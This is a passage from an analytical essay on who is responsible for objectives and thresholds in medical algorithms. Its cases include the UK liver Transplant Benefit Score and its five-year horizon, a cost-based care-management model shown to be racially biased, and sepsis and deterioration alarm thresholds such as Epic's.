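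Operators don't always take the blame. After six known accidents in which the Therac-25, a computerised radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses, lawsuits and press reports focused on the manufacturer and its software. Elish suggests this was because investigators had already found the fault by the time the story became public, the technicians couldn't see that the machine had malfunctioned, and the machine had failed to do what its makers intended. At Three Mile Island and on Flight 447, the automation had largely behaved as designed. Three chosen cases can't establish a rule, but the contrast is worrying for anyone who works under a badly chosen threshold. Software that applies such a threshold is behaving as designed, so investigators who look for a malfunction will find none and may blame the nurse.

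Lawton and colleagues apply the idea to medicine and call the clinician a "liability sink", by analogy with the heat sink that draws heat away from a machine. They add that in England the clinician is the easiest person to sue. The employer usually pays, but only if the clinician is found to have been at fault.

*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes a case in which an endocrinologist examines a thyroid nodule by ultrasound and judges it to be a benign cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. Accepting the flag could lead to needless and possibly harmful care. Overriding it means documenting the decision, reassuring the patient, justifying the lack of a biopsy, and facing liability if the tool was right. Toro-Tobon argues that relying on a "clinician in the loop", as American, European and international health bodies recommend, shifts responsibility for AI safety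 from developers to doctors. Whether doctors are a reliable safeguard has to be settled by experiments on how well people override systems. Whatever those experiments find, the doctor in this example must justify overriding the flag even though nobody in the room can justify the level of suspicion at which the tool raises one.

### Where researchers and clinicians place responsibility

In *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026) reviewed 140 empirical studies published between January 2015 and October 2025. Only 27 discussed the ethics of accountability. Thirteen papers held that the clinician remains responsible, in some cases because AI is not yet reliable or explainable enough for any other arrangement. Two pointed out that influence over decisions is spreading to vendors, developers, implementers and workflow designers, while clinicians remain responsible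 in principle. Strong and colleagues call this a "responsibility-control mismatch".

These figures count the positions researchers took, so they are weak evidence of who gets blamed after a real accident, and two papers are too little to establish a trend. The studies' proposed remedies are more revealing. Twenty-four recommended more explainable AI and 14 recommended better training for clinicians, but only six recommended governance frameworks that specify roles, escalation pathways and regulatory requirements. An explanation may help a doctor judge a doubtful result, but it doesn't make anyone responsible for defending the threshold.

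Nouis and colleagues asked 40 people from one NHS Trust in the West Midlands about responsibility. The group included 28 clinicians, six AI developers and six administrators. Twenty-eight participants said that clinicians should bear primary responsibility for patient outcomes, and 23 said that developers or the institution should share accountability. At least 11 people must therefore have held both views, and they evidently saw no conflict in holding doctors responsible for patients while also holding developers responsible for the software.

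One developer asked whether it is "a user error or an algorithmic fault" when a system gets a patient's urgency wrong. An incident form with only those two categories would misclassify the case that matters most here, in which staff used the system properly and the algorithm ranked patients exactly as its designers intended, but the intended ranking was a bad one.

Nouis and colleagues' study is small and local, and they don't generalise from it. Eighteen of the 58 staff invited declined, some focus groups mixed junior and senior colleagues, and no patients took part. *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* does include patients, who consistently wanted a clearly identifiable human decision-maker. The physicians in that study accepted that they remain accountable even when they don't fully control how a system works, although the researchers'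 framing of responsibility may have encouraged this answer.

### The case for leaving it with the clinician

The patients' wish is a serious reason for keeping the clinician responsible. An injured patient should not have to search through a supplier, a hospital and a regulator for someone who will answer. Spreading responsibility across many people can also leave nobody answerable. Elish cites Helen Nissenbaum's analysis of the Therac-25, in which so many programmers and executives were involved that it was hard to see what key individuals had done.

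Clinicians also have duties that they cannot hand over. *Physician's autonomy in the face of AI support* holds that AI does not change the physician's ethical role. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* compares AI to drugs and devices, and concludes that the treating clinician is generally responsible. It makes an exception for technology that malfunctions, if the doctor could not have foreseen or discovered the fault. That exception covers a broken alarm, but not one that works as intended and makes a trade-off the doctor would have rejected. The comparison with drugs supports assigning responsibility for design, since a doctor answers for prescribing a drug to a particular patient but not for its formula.

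Gundersen and Bærøe (2022), in *The Future Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, describe the clinician-only view as the "ordinary evidence model", in which doctors use an algorithm's output responsibly, as they would any other test result. They reject it partly because doctors have no direct control over development. But they also warn that if designers fix values inside the system, patients may lose the chance to apply their own, such as how much discomfort they would accept for a few more months of life. Whoever answers for a threshold must therefore also answer for whether an individual patient can depart from it.

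Another objection is that hospitals, not developers, choose, configure and validate these systems. This is largely true. Di Palma, De Benedictis and colleagues (2026), in *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making*, list procurement, configuration, data quality, version management and training among the things that shape a consultation before it starts. Toro-Tobon notes that emergency departments often use locally developed risk scores. A supplier may not know how many nurses work on a ward at night. But a hospital that sets a threshold in a configuration menu is making a design choice, because it fixes the setting before any case arises. Suppliers therefore cannot answer for every design choice, but it does not follow that nobody needs to.

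Harms that appear only in use are harder to deal with. Smith and colleagues hold an agent responsible for a consequence if the agent was free to act otherwise and a reasonable person could have foreseen it. They discuss an experimental model that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. It learned that asthma lowered the risk, because hospitals had treated asthmatic patients so intensively that fewer of them died. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home could have discharged the patients who most needed intensive care. Nobody deployed it, and its developers recognised the problem from their knowledge of how asthma is treated. Other harms are less predictable. A hospital may learn only after months of false alarms that its nurses have stopped hurrying to respond. Responsibility for a design choice therefore has to include checking its effects after launch, since someone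 who approves the alarm threshold once and never looks at the log would miss them.

The clinician-only view also assumes that a clinician is involved. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) describes the legal scholar Price's proposal that, in the short term, hospitals give clinicians clear and limited oversight roles, with training and support. In the long term, regulators would evaluate AI systems as independent tools that can work without constant clinician oversight. Once such a system runs without review, no one at the bedside can answer for it.

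### Sharing and grading responsibility

Most of the alternatives divide responsibility. Smith and colleagues want developers and clinicians to share it, and they treat the company as a single group because it may be impossible to trace a harmful output to one programmer. A warning to check the output would relieve the company of some of its responsibility, but not all, because the company can foresee that clinicians will miss some errors. Pan and colleagues would divide accountability in proportion to operational control. Physicians would answer for judgements about individual patients, institutions for local validation, workflow and monitoring, and developers for the model's design and known limitations.

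It is sensible to assign responsibility to whoever controls a choice, but this can make two people responsible for the same one. For example, the supplier's engineer entered the ward alarm's threshold, and the medical director could have changed it. Dividing responsibility into shares works best for paying compensation after an injury, but a specific person should have to explain why r = 9.

*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) offers the most detailed scheme for grading responsibility. Hilbert, who is writing about lawsuits in the United States, starts from the objective function. A person has to specify it before learning can begin, so responsibility has a starting point even if nobody can predict the output. Later decisions add layers of responsibility, which the table applies to the ward alarm.

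| Hilbert's layer | Who acts | In the ward alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Objective function | Investor, developer | Training the model to predict "death or transfer to intensive care" |
| 1. Training and alignment | Developer | Dropping patients with missing measurements |
| 2. Deployment | Provider, deployer | Setting the threshold and choosing the wards |
| 3. User interaction | User | Answering or silencing a page |
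| 4. Duty of care | User, operator | Acting when the log shows that something is wrong |

At each layer, Hilbert asks whether the decision can be attributed to a particular party, whether it caused a foreseeable kind of harm, and how much of the responsibility that party should bear. That share depends on how specifically the party intended the result and on what it knew or should have known. He compares a model to a fair die, whose maker chooses the odds but not any particular roll. In the same way, a hospital that sets its paging threshold at 10% accepts that about eight of every 100 patients who score 8% will deteriorate without a page, though it doesn't choose which ones.

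Hilbert's argument is about machine learning, but his scheme fits older statistical scores at least as well, because their developers often wrote down the weights themselves, which makes their intentions easier to trace. The scheme fits less well where nobody formed an intention, as when a team takes the "optimal" cut-off from its data. Hilbert can still hold the team responsible for what it should have known, but the result then depends on what counts as reasonable care, and few teams have had to write down their ratio. He also acknowledges gaps in existing law, including how to divide responsibility among many contributors, prove fault inside an opaque model, and deal with harms that emerge after deployment.

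Lawton and colleagues suggest changing the software so that the people responsible for a decision also control it. Their diabetes system could predict the results of each treatment, such as future blood tests or the risk of a heart attack, and leave the choice to the doctor and patient instead of recommending insulin. They think clinicians could comfortably accept liability for a decision made this way. The designers would no longer set a threshold for treatment, but they would still decide which outcomes the system shows, and these might omit what a patient cares about most, such as avoiding daily injections.

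## Who decides what the system maximises?

NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation in the UK, has allocated livers using the Transplant Benefit Score since March 2018. The score is calculated from statistical survival models, not machine learning. NHS Blood and Transplant has published many of the papers behind the score, and from these readers can work out who chose much of its objective, though not all of it.

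Before 2018, the transplant centre local to the donor got the first offer of a liver and usually chose its sickest suitable patient, according to *The new National Liver Offering Scheme*, the NHS Blood and Transplant slides that introduced the change. Now a computer ranks patients across the country, and the first offer goes to the named patient at the top. The ranking covers only livers from donors who died of a brain injury, about half of all donor livers according to the British Liver Trust, a patient charity. When a donor dies because the heart has stopped, doctors at a nearby centre still choose the recipient. Patients with sudden liver failure, most children and people who need several organs are on separate lists with higher priority.

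### Two survival models and a subtraction

For each patient who could receive a particular liver, the computer predicts how long the patient would survive on the waiting list without a transplant and how long the patient would survive with this liver. The patient's score is the second prediction minus the first, in days. The policy in force, NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), lists 16 facts about the patient that go into the score, such as age, disease and blood results, and six about the donor.

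Both predictions stop at five years. Each model produces a survival curve, which gives the chance that the patient will still be alive on each future day, and expected survival is the area under that curve up to the end of year five. If a patient has an even chance of dying in exactly one year or living past five, expected survival is half of one year plus half of five, or three years. It would still be three years if the second possibility were living to a hundred, because the calculation excludes survival after year five.

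The curves come from Cox models, a standard tool of medical statistics. A Cox model starts with a baseline curve for a reference patient and raises or lowers the risk for each way a real patient differs from that reference. NHS Blood and Transplant's methods paper *National Liver Offering Scheme* (2021) gives the reference for the waiting list as a 51-year-old man with alcohol-related liver disease. Patients with liver cancer have their own models, in which the reference is a 57-year-old man. At launch, the waiting-list models used data on 4,827 people who joined the list between 2006 and 2012, and the post-transplant models used data on 3,484 transplants from the same years.

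Survival on the waiting list is harder to estimate than survival after a transplant. Most people on the list get a transplant, so nobody can observe how long they would have lived without one. Doctors had also tended to transplant the sickest patients first, so those still waiting were healthier than those who had surgery. To compensate, the statisticians gave extra weight to patients who were still waiting but resembled those who had received transplants.

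"Survival" is itself a proxy here. A patient who becomes too ill for surgery and comes off the waiting list counts as a death. So does a patient whose new liver fails after a transplant, even if that patient lives to receive another. Quality of life isn't counted before or after transplant, so improving it adds nothing to a score unless the patient also lives longer. PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by seven patient organisations, quotes a patient who waited more than three years: "I wasn't living; I was existing."

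### Why older patients score higher

In 2024, researchers modelled how the score treats patients of different ages. They used the ages and blood results of people with chronic liver disease whom the Scottish Liver Transplant Unit had assessed since 2002, and some synthetic data. Of 2,093 patients, 1,808 had complete records and were ill enough to join the waiting list. The median score was 1,317 for patients aged 60 or over and 706 for those aged 25 to 49, although the two groups were equally ill on UKELD, the UK's usual measure of severity, which doctors calculate from blood tests. Some older patients could score high enough for a likely offer with a UKELD below 49, the usual minimum for joining the list, while many younger patients needed a UKELD above 60. The American and Eurotransplant schemes, used for comparison, did not prioritise by age.

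The median survival predictions show where the gap comes from.

| Predicted survival within five years | Aged 60 or over | Aged 25 to 49 |
|---|---|---|
| With a transplant | 1,599 days | 1,573 days |
| Without a transplant | 263 days | 861 days |
| Difference | 1,336 days | 712 days |

The differences only approximately match the median scores, because the difference between two medians is not usually the median of the individual differences. The two groups are 624 days apart, and 598 of those days come from predicted survival without a transplant, so older patients rank higher almost entirely because the model predicts they will die sooner on the list.

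Predicted survival with a transplant hardly differs between the groups, partly because it is capped at five years (about 1,826 days) and both groups are already near that maximum. A young adult who might live another thirty years with a new liver gets no credit for the last twenty-five.

The limit on how many years are counted can decide who gets a liver. In an invented example, a 65-year-old would live one year without a transplant and ten years with one, while a 35-year-old would live three years without and thirty with. Under the present five-year limit, the older patient gains four years and the younger gains two, so the older patient gets the liver. Doubling the limit to ten years makes the gains nine and seven, which leaves the order unchanged. At twelve years they tie at nine. At twenty years the older patient still gains nine but the younger gains seventeen, so the younger patient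 ranks first.

The charities say in their joint statement that the limit was set at five years because longer follow-up was not available when the scheme began. They say the limit understates the benefit to younger people, and they ask for more weight on later years now that more data exist. A defender of the limit could answer that the 65-year-old will be dead in a year, while the 35-year-old has three years in which another liver may become available. The score's effect on older patients also counts in its favour, since death rates on the list evened out across the age range after its introduction. The five-year limit is a value judgement as well as a statistical convenience, because two people could accept every forecast in the example and still disagree about which patient should go first.

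Part of the dispute is factual, though. Few people are still waiting after two years, so the data on survival without a transplant are very sparse after that. Any prediction above 730 days, such as the 861 for younger patients, relies partly on those sparse data. If 861 days is too optimistic, the score ranks younger patients too low even when judged by its own objective.

### Cancer patients and the reference year

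The treatment of liver cancer patients depended on the reference year, a setting that looks much more technical than the horizon. The original models included the year a patient joined the list because risk differed between years. The data had no year for patients who joined after 2012, so the models assigned them the earliest year available, which was 2006 for patients without cancer and 2009 for those with it. In the non-cancer data, 2006 happened to have the highest estimated risk of any year. In the cancer data, estimated risk was about two and a half times as high in 2011 as in 2009. New patients without cancer therefore looked more likely to die on the list, and new patients with cancer less likely, than they would have with other reference years.

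By November 2019, the committee that monitors the scheme had raised concerns about how few offers cancer patients were getting (NHS Blood and Transplant, *National Liver Offering Scheme*, 2020). The Liver Advisory Group, which agrees the allocation rules, set up a working unit of six doctors and two statisticians to investigate. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* (2021) reports the results of replaying a year of the scheme, with 1,194 registrations and 559 donor livers, under 14 versions of the score. Under the version then in use, cancer patients ranked first for 26 livers, or 5%, although they made up 21% of the list. Changing only their reference year, from 2009 to 2011, raised the number to 104. Across all 14 versions, it ranged from 13 to 131.

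The unit could not tell from the data which version was right, so it also judged them by their results. It rejected versions in which cancer patients ranked first much less often than their share of the list, and two in which they ranked first more often. One of those two had the fewest predicted deaths and removals, 42. The version the unit recommended had 48, and ranked cancer patients first for 15% of livers. That version used baseline waiting-list curves built from published studies, because the unit doubted that the observed curves matched clinical experience.

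The recommended version produced 3,886 patient-years of survival on the unit's common measure, against 4,086 for the version in use, with almost the same number of deaths. I read this as a decision to accept a somewhat worse result on the stated objective in return for fairer access, although the estimates are too uncertain to rely much on the exact difference. Younger patients also did worse in the simulation. People aged 17 to 49 received 131 livers, compared with 156 in reality, while people aged 60 or over received 252 instead of 213. The unit acknowledged the shift towards older patients and attributed it to the greater priority for cancer patients, who tend to be older.

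NHS Blood and Transplant updated the score in October 2022, almost three years after the monitoring committee's concern led to a review. Public criticism followed in March 2023, when *The Lancet* published a letter calling for transparency, *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (Attia, Rowe and Harrison, 2023). Rowe had been a member of the working unit. The letter drew responses, which the critics answered in July in *UK liver transplantation allocation algorithm* (Stutchfield, Attia and Rowe, 2023). The patient charities cite both letters in connection with what they call an unintended consequence for liver cancer patients, and in April 2025 they were still asking whether the correction had worked.

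### Fewer deaths on the list

In the scheme's own evaluation, *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, Allen, Taylor and colleagues found that deaths on the waiting list fell significantly in the first two years. Patients survived longer from the day they joined the list, and survival after transplant did not get worse. Several of these researchers had helped to design or oversee the scheme, which is a reason for some caution but not for dismissing registry data on deaths.

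Later figures are more mixed. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* reports that before the scheme, 10% to 11% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Since the scheme began, the yearly figure has ranged from 6% to 12%. The pandemic disrupted some of those years, and a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the score from other changes in liver care. A clear fall in deaths wouldn't settle the argument about age either, because the critics object to how the scheme distributes survival among patients, which total deaths don't measure.

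### Who made the choices

The choice of objective is the easiest to trace. In 2013 the Liver Advisory Group set up a working unit to find which way of offering livers would lead to the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day of joining it. The unit simulated 2013, with its 1,287 registrations, under three rules. Ranking by need gives the liver to the patient who would die soonest without it, ranking by utility to the patient who would live longest after the transplant, and ranking by benefit to the patient who would gain most from it.

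| Rule | Deaths and removals | Patient-years |
|---|---|---|
| Arrangements at the time | 93 | 4,581 |
| Need | 48 | 5,187 |
| Utility | 95 | 4,779 |
| Benefit | 48 | 5,262 |

Ranking by need and ranking by benefit resulted in the same number of deaths. Ranking by benefit gained 75 more patient-years, about three weeks for each person registered. The 45 lives a year that the launch slides promised to save are the difference between 93 and 48 deaths, and ranking by need would have saved as many. The unit might have recommended something else if it had been asked to consider quality of life or long waits, but it was asked to consider only deaths and survival. A 2012 conference had already concluded that benefit was the most appropriate aim.

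Other choices are harder to follow.

| Choice | What NHS Blood and Transplant has published | Where the trail stops |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking by benefit | Working unit recommended it in November 2014; Liver Advisory Group approved it in principle in May 2015 | Traceable to a committee and a month |
| Five-year horizon | Appears in the slides and technical papers | Who chose it, and why |
| Reserved share for rarer conditions | Liver Advisory Group approved the idea in May 2015; the share was 3% in the slides and is now 10% | Who raised it |
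| Reference years 2006 and 2009 | Working unit recommended replacing them in November 2021 | Who first chose them |
| Untested change to the matching software | Live from 11 to 19 September 2019 | Who released it |
| Suspension of named offers in the pandemic | Medical team and chair of the Liver Advisory Group agreed it on 27 March 2020 | Traceable to named offices and a day |
| "Inpatient status" set to zero | Took effect on 23 May 2023, after discussion in the monitoring committee and the Liver Advisory Group's Core Group | Who took the decision, and why |

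No one is identified as having chosen the time horizon, and this omission matters most because the horizon can change the results so much. The policy's definition of the score refers only to "expected survival", so a patient who looked it up would not learn that the calculation stops at five years.

The reserved share is for "variant syndromes", a group of conditions such as familial amyloidosis for which a transplant is justified but the score is not used. For each liver that reaches the main adult lists, the computer makes a random draw, with a 90% chance of offering it by benefit score and a 10% chance of offering it to the variant list, starting with the patient who has waited longest. The percentages follow each group's share of new registrations. Over the scheme's first ninety months, 491 of 4,910 livers (10%) went to the variant list, so the higher share must have applied from the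 launch or very soon after. For variant patients, the scheme allocates livers by proportional share and waiting time instead of maximising benefit.

The problem with the inpatient factor arose from a rule that sounds purely statistical. Clinical judgement had guided the choice of factors in the original models, but for the 2022 update the working unit decided to keep only those that were statistically significant. Inpatient status met that test. In the updated non-cancer model, inpatients had an estimated 0.55 times the risk of otherwise similar outpatients, whereas the original model had found almost no difference. It would be surprising if people ill enough to be in hospital were really at lower risk. A lower risk on the waiting list means longer predicted survival without a transplant, and so a lower score. If NHS Blood and Transplant installed that estimate, being in hospital lowered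 patients' scores for more than seven months. This seems the most likely reason for setting the factor to zero, though the organisation's review does not give it. The allocation policy dated October 2025 still lists inpatient status among the factors in the score.

The September 2019 change was an accident, so nobody decided to make it. It went live alongside planned updates to the kidney and pancreas schemes and altered how many patients appeared as named candidates for a liver. Someone still had to be responsible for testing the software before release, but the review's account of the episode does not identify who.

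The committees behind these decisions consist mostly of specialists. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Terms of Reference for Organ Specific Advisory Groups* gives votes on the Liver Advisory Group to two clinicians from each transplant centre and a representative for children, while commissioners and health departments attend without a vote. The plan for the monitoring committee included a lay member and a patient group. According to the British Liver Trust, the medical director and senior management team make the final decisions. They are therefore formally responsible for the scheme, but there is no sign that they considered several of its numbers.

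### The 2025 review

In 2025 a committee reviewed the scheme, including its objective. PSC Support, a charity for people with primary sclerosing cholangitis (a bile duct disease that often begins in early adulthood), describes the main recommendations in *NLOS*, its response to the draft report. The committee favoured a score based on need that would include quality of life and other clinical factors. It also recommended that age should no longer count as an unadjusted variable, that stakeholders should have a tool to calculate scores, and that patients should be able to appeal against their priority. Such appeals would differ from the work of the existing national panel, which considers patients who fall outside the criteria for joining the list.

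Scoring patients by need instead of benefit would not by itself close the age gap. Nearly all of the gap in the Edinburgh figures comes from predicted survival without a transplant, and a need score would use the same prediction if it kept the present waiting-list model. The separate recommendation on age therefore matters more to younger patients. If the new score used UKELD instead of the waiting-list model, the two age groups in the Edinburgh study would have scored the same.

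PSC Support also complains that changes agreed earlier had still not been implemented after more than five years. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Summary from Statistics and Clinical Research* (2025) reports that statisticians were still examining the likely effects of the new recommendations in November 2025. In *Medical Director Bulletin*, the organisation's medical director, Manas (2025), announced that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe, the co-author of the *Lancet* letters, would lead its implementation with the statistician Lisa Mumford. His announcement, in the issue for December 2025 and January 2026, gave no date for a new score, and at the start of 2026 patients were still being ranked according to the objective chosen in 2014. The same bulletin reports that the advisory groups' meetings are now valid only if patient partners are present.

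### An objective chosen by a vendor

American hospitals have used commercial software to select patients with complex needs for extra help, such as additional nursing support and appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used product in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. The vendor had designed it to predict the cost of each patient's care in the coming year, as a proxy for how much care the patient would need. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score, even though the software did not use race as an input.

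The researchers trained alternative models on the same data to see how much the objective mattered. Black patients made up about 14% of the highest-risk group when a model predicted cost, compared with about 27% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. Cost had some merit as an objective, since hospitals record it carefully and the programmes were partly meant to save money. But the vendor chose it internally, with no equivalent of the Liver Advisory Group's consultation or published simulations. The researchers could expose its effect only because they had a hospital's records alongside the software's scores. They took their findings to the vendor, which confirmed them in its own national data and worked with them on a measure combining cost and health that reduced the bias by 84%.

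## Who decides how many false alarms a missed patient is worth?

Hospitals use alarms to spot sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and other kinds of deterioration. An alarm prompts staff to call in more senior or more intensive care. The thresholds that designers and hospitals have used or recommended imply that catching one true case is worth from less than half a false alarm to nineteen false alarms. Some designers and hospitals chose their thresholds after weighing the workload, but at least one threshold had no reasoning behind it.

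Kaiser Permanente, a large American health system, runs an alarm called the Advance Alert Monitor on general wards in Northern California. It is a statistical model, a form of logistic regression. Every six hours it estimates each patient's risk of deteriorating in the next twelve, and a risk of 8% or more brings a rapid response nurse and then a doctor. The formula derived earlier puts the threshold at 1/(1 + r), where r is the benefit of catching a true case divided by the harm of a false alarm. Turned round, it gives

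r = (1 − threshold) / threshold.

For Kaiser, r is 0.92/0.08, or 11.5, so catching one true case is worth about 11.5 false alarms. *Incorporating an Early Detection System Into Routine Clinical Practice* (2016), which describes the first two hospitals to use the alarm, reports that staff evaluate 10 to 12 patients for each true case. The 9 to 11 false alarms among them are slightly fewer than 11.5, as expected, because 11.5 applies to a patient exactly at the threshold and most patients who set off the alarm are above it.

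The calculation holds only if the model is calibrated. It also assumes that every true case brings the same benefit and every false alarm does the same harm, although the twentieth false alarm of a shift probably does more harm than the first, because by then staff have begun to ignore them. Finally, it should count only the benefit that the alarm itself adds. Kaiser's alarm catches only 25% of deteriorations, but the hospitals kept all their usual ways of calling for help, so a nurse may well notice a patient whom the alarm misses. An alarm adds less on such a ward than on one where nobody is watching.

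Comparing r between hospitals also requires caution, because a higher r does not show that one hospital cares more about its patients than another. Kaiser's model produces a new score every six hours, while the system described next produces one every five minutes, so a "false alarm" is a different event in each.

### The unexplained 0.72

*Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* (Boulanger, 2026) describes MedROAD V3, a bedside system that combines three machine-learning models to estimate the chance that, within twelve hours, a heart patient in intensive care will need drugs to support circulation, need a ventilator, or die. Boulanger tested it on past records from a Boston hospital, so its mistakes in the test harmed no patients.

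The system raised an alert when the estimated risk reached 0.72. The formula then gives an r of 0.28/0.72, or about 0.4, which makes one false alarm two and a half times as bad as catching a deteriorating patient is good. An intensive care unit would be strange to believe this, and there is no sign that anyone did. The threshold was in the configuration file, labelled as maximising F1, a common measure of accuracy, but Boulanger found that "nothing derived it from anything".

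The test covered 160,748 five-minute windows that were not used to train the models. Only 621 of them reached 0.72. The alarm went off in 4.3% of the windows in the twelve hours before a deterioration, and at least once in 12.9% of the stays in which a patient deteriorated. Yet the model ranked patients reasonably well and its probabilities were accurate, so it would have passed the usual tests of a prediction model. Boulanger points out that hospitals are unlikely to notice this kind of failure. Nurses complain about an alarm that goes off all night, but not about one that hardly ever sounds.

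The software now calculates the threshold that maximises F1 on patients held back from training, and stores it with the model. In this test that threshold was 0.153, which implies that a true case is worth about 5.5 false alarms. Boulanger also reports the thresholds needed to reach three targets for the share of windows caught. The last column below applies the formula to each threshold.

| Threshold | Windows before a deterioration that it catches | Alerts that are correct | Implied false alarms per true case |
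|---|---|---|---|
| 0.720 | 4.3% | not reported | 0.4 |
| 0.153 | 35.2% | 27.9% | 5.5 |
| 0.037 | 80% | 10.3% | 26 |
| 0.023 | 90% | 8.0% | 42 |
| 0.012 | 95% | 6.8% | 82 |

Like the "optimal" cut-off described earlier, this threshold comes from the data and implies an exchange rate that nobody chose. F1 combines the share of cases caught with the share of alerts that are correct. In terms of counts,

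F1 = 2 × true alerts / (all alerts + all true cases).

One more alert, about a patient with risk p, adds on average 2p to the top of the fraction and 1 to the bottom, so F1 rises only if 2p is greater than the current F1. The best threshold for a calibrated model is therefore half the highest F1 it can reach. Boulanger's figures fit this rule. Catching 35.2% of windows with 27.9% of alerts correct gives an F1 of about 0.31, and half of that is close to the threshold of 0.153.

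The implied exchange rate therefore depends on the model's accuracy. If a better model reached an F1 of 0.6, its threshold would be 0.30 and its r about 2.3. A true case would then be worth less than half as many false alarms as before, though nothing had changed for the patients or the nurses. The derivation also shows that the old label was almost certainly wrong. F1 cannot exceed 1, so the threshold that maximises it for a calibrated model is never above 0.5.

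Boulanger used F1 because it penalises incorrect alerts, and staff learn to override an alarm that is often wrong. That justifies giving false alarms some weight, but it doesn't show that F1 gives them the right weight. Boulanger also works through the cost formula with a missed case counted as five times as bad as a false alarm, which gives a threshold of about 0.17. This is close to 0.153, but the similarity doesn't support either number, because the ratio of five is only an illustration. Boulanger knows of no study that has measured the ratio for such alarms, and advises each hospital to work out its own with local staff.

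The choice of threshold also depends on how the system delivers alerts. With the threshold set to catch about 90% of the windows, the system would send 21.2 alerts per patient per day. Grouping repeated alerts about the same episode reduces this to 2.1, while still catching 99% of the stays in which a patient deteriorated. A false alarm that arrives once does much less harm than one that returns every five minutes, so a hospital that groups its alerts can accept a lower threshold. Boulanger has not yet recalculated the threshold for grouped alerts.

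### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems sells electronic health records to many American hospitals, and its sepsis alarm became one of the most widely used in the country. The first version, released in 2018, was a regression model with fixed coefficients. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, between December 2018 and October 2019. The study compared the model's scores, which the software recalculated every 15 minutes, with a definition of sepsis based on clinical criteria and diagnostic codes. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, or 7%.

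The model's AUROC was 0.63, meaning that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis had a 63% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. A coin toss would give 50%. With the threshold at 6 out of 100, the alarm went off for 18% of all patients and still missed 67% of those with sepsis.

Michigan's hospital operations committee chose 6 from a range of 5 to 8 that Epic suggested, according to *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024). Karandeep Singh, who helped to run the 2021 study and headed the hospital's committee on clinical AI, describes the score as a percentage chance of sepsis in the next six hours, according to Piatek, in *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*. On that reading, Epic's range allowed a hospital to value a true case at between 11.5 and 19 false alarms, and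 Michigan settled on about 16. These ratios assume that the score matches the actual chance of sepsis, but the 2021 study found the model poorly calibrated, so a committee that relied on them when choosing 6 would have been misled.

Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic blamed the setting, saying that the researchers "picked a low threshold value" in a "hypothetical configuration". The company said that a low threshold would suit a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, but that ward doctors and nurses would need a higher one, so each health system must set thresholds for each type of user. The principle is sound, because a false alarm disrupts a busy ward nurse more than a team whose job is to check on patients. But Michigan was using a threshold of 6 for its real alerts, which was within Epic's own range. If a threshold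 turns out badly under this arrangement, the vendor and the hospital can each blame the other, because the hospital chose it on the vendor's recommendation.

Part of the dispute was about values. The alarm flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time. The researchers presented this as a poor return because it was only 7% of the sepsis cases, while Epic presented the same 183 as patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. The alarm went off for 6,971 patients, or about 38 for each of the 183. Both sides could accept that figure and still disagree about whether flagging 38 patients is too many for one who might have got antibiotics sooner. The burden is heavier if staff respond to every repeat alert. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that staff who reassessed patients each time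 the score passed 6 would have evaluated 109 for each one who developed sepsis in the next four hours.

Kamran and colleagues then asked whether the alerts came early enough to be useful. In 77,582 stays at the same hospital, they looked for the first sign that a doctor already suspected sepsis, such as an order for antibiotics or a blood culture. In 85% of sepsis cases, such an order came before the patient met the formal criteria. At a threshold of 6, the alarm performed much worse when the researchers left out predictions made after that first sign.

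| Predictions included | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

About 5% of all stays involved sepsis, so in the last row the alarm did roughly as well as picking patients at random. An order for a blood test does not prove that a doctor had recognised sepsis, but the drop is too large for this to explain much of it. In the formula's terms, most of the true alerts had little benefit because staff had already begun to act. Moving the threshold from 6 to 5 or 8 would not have solved this.

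The newer MedROAD system may have a milder form of the same weakness. Boulanger trained a version on only the 29 inputs that describe how staff monitored and documented a patient, such as whether anyone had ordered a lactate test. That version reached an AUROC of 0.767, compared with 0.815 with all the inputs, so some of MedROAD's alerts may flag what doctors already suspect. Removing those 29 inputs lowered the AUROC by only 0.007, and Boulanger would run a trial without them.

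Epic released a second version in 2022, a machine-learning model that each hospital can tune on its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems and found that it performed much better than the first. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and from 0.80 to 0.90 when they counted only predictions made before a clinician's first order. The results from 2021 and 2024 therefore don't show how well the current version performs. They still matter to many patients, because in August 2025 more than 100 organisations were using the original version and 95 were using the new one.

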